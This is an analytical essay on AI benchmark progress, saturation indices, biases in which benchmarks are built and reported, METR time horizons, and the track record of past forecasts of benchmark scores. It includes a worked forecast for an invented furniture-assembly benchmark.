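Suppose that a share p of all tasks fits the pattern and that someone draws three tasks at random. The chance that all three fit is p × p × p. That is 73% if p is 90%, and 12.5% if p is 50%. By the usual statistical standard, researchers reject a value of p if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Three successes out of three therefore rule out only shares below

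0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37.

Three randomly chosen tasks could all fit the pattern even if it failed on up to 63% of tasks. To show that at least 90% of tasks fit, researchers would need to test 29 random tasks without a failure.

The lower limit of 37% is too high, because the calculation treats the three cases as independent, and systems for each used methods from the others. If the three amount to two independent cases, the limit falls to 22%, and if they amount to one, to 5%.

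The three tasks are also not a random sample. They are famous partly because AI matched people on them. If a task had to reach parity with people to get onto the list, every task on the list would fit the pattern, and the list would set no lower limit on how common the pattern is elsewhere. A better test needs many more benchmarks, including forgotten ones.

### Thousands of benchmarks

The broadest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language, using results from the website Papers With Code. The site had results from three or more dates for only 51% of the benchmarks.

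The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the record curves into three groups by shape. They included only curves with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark with several metrics has several curves.)

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a long halt | 378 | 35% |
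| Long halt, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Steady growth, which ImageNet's curve resembles, is the most common shape, but more than half of the curves look different. The researchers concluded that progress on individual tasks usually follows no clear pattern and is prone to unexpected bursts.

The shares are rough, because the shape of a curve depends on when the data end. The survey had no human baselines for most benchmarks, so it measured each gain against the total progress so far:

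(new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record).

Whether a curve seems to have stalled can depend on when the data end. VCR's early gain of 22.8 points is 72% of all its progress up to November 2022, when the curve seems to have nearly stalled, but only 56% of its progress up to July 2024. Some of the 378 curves that had stopped rising may also have started rising again since.

Missing results also distort the shapes, since a steady rise looks like a sudden jump if the records in between are absent. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers checked 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets. Fourteen of the papers reported a new record, which suggests that Papers With Code had captured about a third of all records. Because this estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%.

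The survey offers some evidence that different language tasks progressed at about the same time. Gains on language benchmarks were modest until 2018, and many of the largest came in 2018 and 2019, around the time of BERT. The timing varied more in computer vision. Intensive work on image classification began in 2013, while notable advances in processing 3D scenes began in 2016 and in generating images in 2017.

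The survey measures progress against each benchmark's own best score so far, so it can't show how many benchmarks reached human parity. A typical benchmark in the survey has far fewer reported results than ImageNet or SQuAD.

### How many benchmarks have saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* applies its saturation index to 60 text benchmarks for language models. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For a model with score s on a test of n questions, the researchers estimate the standard error, or typical chance variation, as

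√(s × (1 − s) / √n).

They combine the standard errors of the two models into one for the gap, E = √(E₁² + E₅²), and calculate

saturation index = exp(−(gap / E)²).

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. Then E is 4.4 points, the gap is 0.45 times E, and the index is 0.82. If all five models had the same score, the index would be 1.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers classify as high. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

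The figure of 29 depends heavily on dividing by √n in the formula, rather than by n as in the textbook standard error. The researchers used √n to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With n, E in the example would be only 0.44 points and the index would be almost zero, so the same benchmark would count as far from saturated. When the researchers tried n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

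The researchers also tested which features of a benchmark go with saturation.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 with set answers, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No clear difference |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
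| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

The result for private benchmarks is weak because there were only four, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Popularity made little difference once the researchers accounted for age. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but these groups also differed in age overall, so the advantage is uncertain.

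In a model that combined all the features, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone had only a modest effect. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though chance could explain the difference.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the models in the example had scored 90% and 88% on 400 questions instead of 10,000, the index would have been 0.96 instead of 0.82. More questions do help to separate models, but the index would differ between small and large tests even if models scored the same on both.

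Benchmarks also saturate at very different scores. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to four types of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum.

Majumdar's explanation is that a prompt does not always determine the right answer. He defines each task's ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely before anyone reads the prompt, and two are equally likely afterwards. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1 bit, so the ceiling is two-thirds. No model can reliably tell which of the two remaining answers will be marked correct, just as no VQA system could know whether a particular person would say "right" or "right side".

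This would explain why some curves flatten early, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Scores on writing tests could also stall because the models write badly or because the scoring is unreliable.

### Which tasks get a benchmark?

Both surveys cover only tasks for which someone built a benchmark. A benchmark can't show which system is better if every system scores zero or every system scores 100%. Designers therefore look for tasks that are difficult but that systems can almost do, and performance on those tasks is the most likely to improve soon.

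Suppose, for example, that AI is improving quickly at 30 of 100 tasks and slowly at the other 70. If researchers build benchmarks for 24 of the fast tasks but only 14 of the slow ones, then 24 of the 38 benchmarks, or 63%, will show fast progress, although only 30% of the tasks do.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says its own data may favour areas where AI is improving quickly. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it thinks it plausible that researchers choose benchmark areas in which progress is likely in the months after publication. It adds that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks. Some tests have the opposite bias, because their makers looked for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

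Selection continues after a benchmark is released. For one part of its sample, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. This suits a study of benchmarks in current use, but it leaves out tests that developers tried once or ignored.

Charts of AI progress are even more selective. Between 2024 and 2026, Stanford HAI added five benchmarks to its chart and removed three, including VCR. Systems had matched people on VCR by then, so removing it did not hide a failure, but the 2026 chart does not show that matching them took more than five years.

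The 2026 chart also omits some of the weakest results in the same chapter. It leaves out all tests of robots, as well as ClockBench, which has a human baseline and could have been included. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the chart covers only tasks that can be evaluated in a structured way and may not capture everything AI needs to do in practice.

Reports can also drop benchmarks because scores have stopped improving. The 2024 report lists 15 benchmarks dropped since the previous year, 12 of which had shown no improvement. On some, such as VQA, AI had passed the human baseline. The list also includes two text summarisation tests, where the lack of new records does not show that AI had mastered the task.

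### Science questions, software and robots

Outside these three kinds of task, recent results range from far above human level to near failure. The table gives figures from Stanford HAI's 2026 report. A dash means the report gives no comparable figure.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier score | Latest score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | – | 93.0% (2025) | 81.2% |
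| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | – | 76.8% (February 2026) | – |
| WebArena | Completing tasks on websites | 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) | 78.2% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's programs | 12% (2024) | 66.3% (2025) | 72.4% |
| RLBench | Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | 48% (2022) | 89.4% (January 2026) | – |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Housework by a simulated robot | – | 12.4% (2025) | – |

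GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of fast progress. The test dates from 2023, and OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline in late 2024 with a score of 87.7%. AI took about a year to reach that baseline, less than half the time it took to reach the human F1 baseline on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified looks just as fast in Stanford HAI's overview, which reports a rise from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Those figures appear to be percentages of the human baseline, which is the scale used in the chart they describe. In February 2026, the best model solved 76.8% of the tasks.

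Even the raw score is hard to interpret. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites an OpenAI audit that found faulty checks in many of the tasks models often failed. Some of these checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software during training. The benchmark may therefore understate models' ability on some tasks and overstate it on others.

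WebArena and OSWorld had not reached parity in these figures, but their scores rose quickly. In log-odds, WebArena gained 2.8 in about two and a half years and OSWorld gained 2.7 in less than two. Both rose at least as fast as SQuAD 1.1 (1.0 a year) and more than twice as fast as ImageNet (0.4 a year). Newer models may well have closed the remaining gaps of four and six points.

The slowest case in the table is housework. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 activities in simulated homes, based on a survey of the chores people would like robots to do. The winning team in a 2025 contest completed 12.4% of the contest's tasks and scored 26% with partial credit for unfinished ones.

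The highlights of Stanford HAI's report describe this result as success in 12% of "real household tasks". The chores were realistic, but the robots and homes were simulated. A real home could be harder, since a physical robot has to cope with worn parts, poor lighting and objects that nobody modelled.

A low score does not by itself show slow progress. The best systems on OSWorld also scored about 12% in 2024, and about a year later they were within six points of people. This report has results from only one BEHAVIOR-1K contest, so the rate of progress on that benchmark is unknown.

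Progress may be slower with robots because their training data are scarce. Language models learn from billions of pages of existing text, but robot data come from running a physical robot or a detailed simulation. Stanford HAI describes both as slow and expensive.

Still, the RLBench record rose by about 0.7 a year in log-odds, faster than ImageNet's. RLBench uses short tasks in a controlled setting and provides 100 demonstrations of each, whereas chores in BEHAVIOR-1K have many steps. A robot that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete a 20-step chore only 12% of the time. Task length could therefore explain much of the difference between the two results.

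AI can also do some physical tasks. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week, mostly in good weather and with staff available to help remotely. Stanford HAI's chart does not include driving, although it is one of the most widely used applications of AI in the physical world.

### Comparing tasks by length

METR's comparison avoids the percentage scale by asking how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

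1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t))).

The slope β measures how much harder tasks become as they get longer. METR's software tasks have a slope of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR also corrects for lucky guesses.

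The researchers applied this method to existing benchmarks and used a different one for Tesla's self-driving software. The results date from July 2025.

| Area | Time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and software | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

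METR found that horizons grew roughly exponentially, or faster, in every area where the measure worked. This is the best evidence for a general pattern, because it covers quite different tasks and doesn't depend on how close a benchmark is to 100%. But the speeds vary greatly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every three months, as on one set of competition mathematics problems, grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

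Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and software. Poor vision may explain part of this gap, since OSWorld attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But it can't explain all of it, because models also had a short horizon on WebArena, where they can work from a text description of the page.

The OSWorld estimate is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for that benchmark, not results for individual tasks. It therefore assumed that OSWorld tasks get harder with length at the same rate as software tasks. If the actual rate is different, the estimated horizon would change.

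A system can approach the human baseline on OSWorld without being able to work at a computer for an hour, because the benchmark contains few long tasks. The typical task takes a person about two minutes, or 2.8 minutes after METR's correction for tasks that people fail. With a slope of 0.6, the later score of 66.3% would correspond to a horizon of only about six minutes.

For some tasks, such as answering questions about videos, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, even though it answered almost a fifth of the questions about the shortest videos incorrectly. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches of video were hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini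 on 3,000 questions from another test, which marks the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts made little or no difference to the model's accuracy.

This also limits what the comparison can show about the original three tasks. METR names ImageNet only as a possible subject for future work, and none of its benchmarks resembles SQuAD or VQA. Most photographs take a person only moments to classify, and a rare breed of dog is hard to identify because it requires knowledge, not many steps.

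METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. It also predicts that time horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

METR has little evidence about the slow end of that range. Computer use was the only area it compared that had a horizon of minutes or less, so the data can't show whether areas that start far behind usually catch up. The comparison also omits most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR identifies as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

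## What could a forecaster infer from a general pattern?

Someone who believes that AI progress on benchmarks follows a general pattern could mean any of three things, and each would support different predictions.

- Direction: AI systems eventually match people on most benchmarks that attract serious effort. A forecaster could then expect parity on a popular new benchmark but could not say when.
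- Timing: systems match people within a typical span of years. A forecaster could then give a range of dates.
- Meaning: systems that match people on a test can also do the activity it stands for about as well as people. Only this claim would let a forecaster predict anything outside the test.

A forecaster has the strongest evidence for the direction of progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) followed 14 benchmarks and found that the best score on every major one rose between 2020 and 2025. The study fitted its curves to the highest score so far, which cannot fall, so the finding rules out only a complete standstill. The benchmarks passed 90% at different times, so the data give little support to forecasts of timing.

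The words "that attract serious effort" also narrow the claim a lot. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces Papers With Code data in which only 62% of tasks have results from three or more dates. Researchers may have abandoned some of the others because scores weren't rising. A forecaster can't know on the day a benchmark is released whether it will attract effort.

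Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate "within years or even months". That may well be true, but someone scheduling a replacement benchmark needs to know whether saturation will take years or months.

### Parity as weak evidence of ability

Evidence for direction does not carry over to meaning, and it can even count against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the next generation of systems will have the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Systems with the ability match people on the benchmark 95% of the time, and systems without it do so 10% of the time. If the systems match people, the chance that they have the ability rises to

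0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90%.

Now suppose that systems without the ability match people 80% of the time, either because developers work hard on the benchmark or because it contains many shortcuts. Parity then raises the forecaster's estimate only from 50% to 54%. Systems would match people on 88% of such benchmarks, compared with 53% of the more demanding ones, so the direction claim would look stronger even though each case of parity would be weaker evidence of the ability.

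Counting parity dates can't show which of these situations is closer to the truth. Finding out requires new test questions or results from the activity itself. For example, image classifiers kept most of their ImageNet accuracy on new photographs, but adding one sentence to each paragraph cut the average score of SQuAD systems by more than half. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* accepts that scores near a benchmark's ceiling may show mastery of a task, but only if the benchmark is valid, which a high score cannot establish.

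### A forecast for an invented benchmark

Suppose researchers release a benchmark on 1 January 2027 in which the task is to judge whether a half-built piece of furniture in a photograph matches its assembly instructions. The best system scores 45% and people score 85%. To estimate when AI will match people, a forecaster could start with how long it took to do so on earlier benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Months to parity |
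|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 12 |
| OSWorld | about 20 |
| MMMU (medium expert baseline) | about 24 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 27 |
| VQA v2 | about 48 |
| ImageNet | about 60 |
| Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) | 67 |

OSWorld is in the table because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a 2025 record of 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.4%. That margin is less than one of the benchmark's 361 tasks, and Stanford HAI gives a lower record of 66.3%. LongBench v2 is not in the table because AI had already passed its human baseline at release, which AI had not done on the furniture test.

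If the new benchmark resembles these eight, its time to parity is equally likely to fall in any of nine places: before the fastest, between any two neighbours, or after the slowest. Seven of the nine lie between the fastest time, 10 months, and the slowest, 67 months. This gives a 78% chance of parity between November 2027 and August 2032, with a middle date of February 2029.

That is already a wide range, and it changes with the comparison cases.

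| Comparison cases | Middle date | Fastest to slowest | Chance of parity in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | February 2029 | November 2027 – August 2032 | 78% |
| ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1 and VQA v2 | January 2031 | April 2029 – January 2032 | 50% |
| The five that use images | January 2031 | September 2028 – August 2032 | 67% |
| The three released since 2023 | September 2028 | January 2028 – January 2029 | 50% |

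The middle date moves by more than two years depending on which benchmarks a forecaster chooses, and a forecaster could defend any of these choices. They might choose the five image benchmarks because the furniture test also uses images, or the newest benchmarks because systems have changed a great deal since 2015.

However, the newest group is biased because it includes only benchmarks that have already reached parity, and recent benchmarks can only have done so quickly. A benchmark from 2023, for example, cannot have taken five years to reach parity by 2026. WebArena, also from 2023, had gone about two and a half years without parity by early 2026. Adding it moves the group's middle date only to November 2028, but leaves the range without an upper end, because nobody knows how long WebArena will take to reach parity.

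Including old benchmarks on which systems never matched people would change the forecast far more. If there were one such benchmark for each of the eight in the table, the chance of parity by February 2029 would fall from 50% to 25%, and the chance by August 2032 would be only 50%.

An even split is plausible. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, about 45% of the benchmarks more than five years old had not saturated. Saturation is only a rough proxy for parity with humans, though, because the best models can reach human level and still differ clearly from one another.

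The forecast also changes if systems still haven't matched people on the furniture test by 1 January 2029. Only the four slowest of the original eight cases then remain relevant, and the middle date moves to July 2031.

### Using the starting score

The method so far does not account for how far systems have to go. Going from 45% to 85% on the furniture test is a gain of 1.94 in log-odds. On the five older benchmarks in the comparison of curves, systems gained between 0.14 and 1.8 a year, so at those speeds reaching parity would take between 13 months and almost 14 years. Including the starting score widens the range, because past speeds varied even more than past times to parity.

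A forecaster who believes in a general capability factor can do better, at least on paper. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the leading models rises by about 0.6 units a year, and they propose projecting that trend forward. If the furniture test has slope α, which measures how sharply scores respond to capability, then

years to parity = 1.94 / (0.6 × α).

A slope of 1 gives 3.2 years, or March 2030. A slope of 2 gives 1.6 years, or August 2028. The test's makers could estimate the slope at release by running several models of known capability.

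The same calculation can use training compute instead of time. At the Llama models' rate of 0.4 units per tenfold increase in compute, and with a slope of 2, reaching parity on the furniture test would take roughly 260 times as much compute if nothing else about the models improved.

Both versions rely on the assumption that the test requires the same capability as the benchmarks used to establish the trend. A forecaster who made this assumption about ClockBench would have expected models that do well on university exams to read clocks well too.

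### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark tests the classification of CIFAR-10 photographs altered to mislead the system. Participants on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

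Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

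The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. This may be partly because Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 using software without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by then.

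The MATH forecast was far too low because Google's Minerva results, which included the 50.3% score, appeared on the day the forecast came due. Until then the record had been about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, even a good estimate of the long-run trend can miss badly on a particular date.

The errors also differed by type of task. Forecasts were within four points on both vision tests but much too low on both text tests. Raising every forecast because "AI progresses faster than people expect" would have made the forecast for altered images worse.

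At least some groups made better forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports outcomes of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were well within the ranges Steinhardt had published a year earlier, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did.

Hypermind's participants again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt criticised it in July 2022. He estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. The participants would have made a better forecast if they had considered what known methods could already achieve. Steinhardt had listed likely sources of improvement in advance, and most of them contributed, though he cautions that his record consists of only two forecasts.

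A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
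| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups were least surprised by the reading comprehension result, but they had still thought it less likely than not. The same people expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. That comparison covers 38 questions on several subjects, many of them about things that change slowly or rarely happen. It doesn't show that extending a trend works well for AI benchmarks.

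The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in a survey from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard questions of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

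The expert forecast was clearly too low, but as a reader pointed out under the article, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With so few problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time.

Forecasts are not always too low. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict scores for 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, a score of 1 matches the level of human experts.

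| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast mostly good, except on Cybench. At the time, OSWorld's outcome was listed as 66.3%, about six points above the forecast. The corrected figure is almost 13 points above it, so the forecasts were good on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and clearly too low on two.

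These participants were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a year of fast progress, and this was only one year. Even bold forecasts can quickly become outdated. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that their mid-January prediction of AI's time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

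### Planning for a short life

Benchmarks, and safety rules that depend on them, should come with a plan for replacement. The early end of a forecast matters more for that plan than the middle. Based on the eight comparison cases, systems have a one in nine chance of matching people on the furniture test within ten months and a one in three chance within 20 months. Past forecasts of scores have more often been too low than too high, so a cautious planner would assume somewhat higher odds.

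Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem of having no replacement for a test that models have maxed out. Anthropic's safety policy defined a capability level called ASL-4, which includes the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, tests had been enough to rule out this level for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model did not have the ability.

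They may have been right, but outsiders can't repeat a staff survey on the next model, and the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging. A harder test, prepared before the old one became too easy, would have been a better basis for the decision.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends that designers decide at the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark. It also suggests regularly replacing some questions, keeping a changing subset secret, and publishing the uncertainty of each score. The study did not test whether these measures work, and its data showed no clear benefit from secret questions. Setting a retirement rule in advance still seems sound, because it doesn't depend on predicting the date.

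### Do scores run ahead of usefulness?

A forecaster could also conclude that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, so a parity date should not by itself change anyone's plans. Stanford HAI warns that strong benchmark results do not always translate into real-world usefulness, even when the scores are valid. Not all scores are valid, and a review of nine widely used benchmarks found that between 2% and 42% of the questions were invalid.

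The gap between a test and the work can be large, as with RE-Bench, which METR built to measure how far AI can automate AI research. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, above the level of human experts, but that score covers only five of the seven problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model. Epoch AI notes that these problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require working on several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. It concludes that a high score does not imply AI can automate such research.

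The problem remains even when a test is closer to paid work. Stanford HAI reports scores of 60–90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. An accountant could make good use of a system that gets 90% of tax questions right, but someone would still have to find the 10% it got wrong. That checking may take up much of the time saved, and the score doesn't measure it.

Results outside the tests are mixed, however. The AI Digest's participants, a group of AI optimists, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier. Customers evidently found the systems worth paying for sooner than the participants had expected.

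Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since companies also pay for tools they are only trying out, and a risk rating is the developer's own judgment. Still, the two results make it hard to argue that real-world effects always lag behind scores. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that scores are a poor guide to the size and timing of those effects in either direction.

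A forecaster who cares about the effects therefore needs to measure them directly. Epoch AI suspects that participants did worse on real-world questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Many organisations already have a person supervise their AI, so such a test would come closer to measuring what AI adds to their work than comparing separate scores for people and AI.
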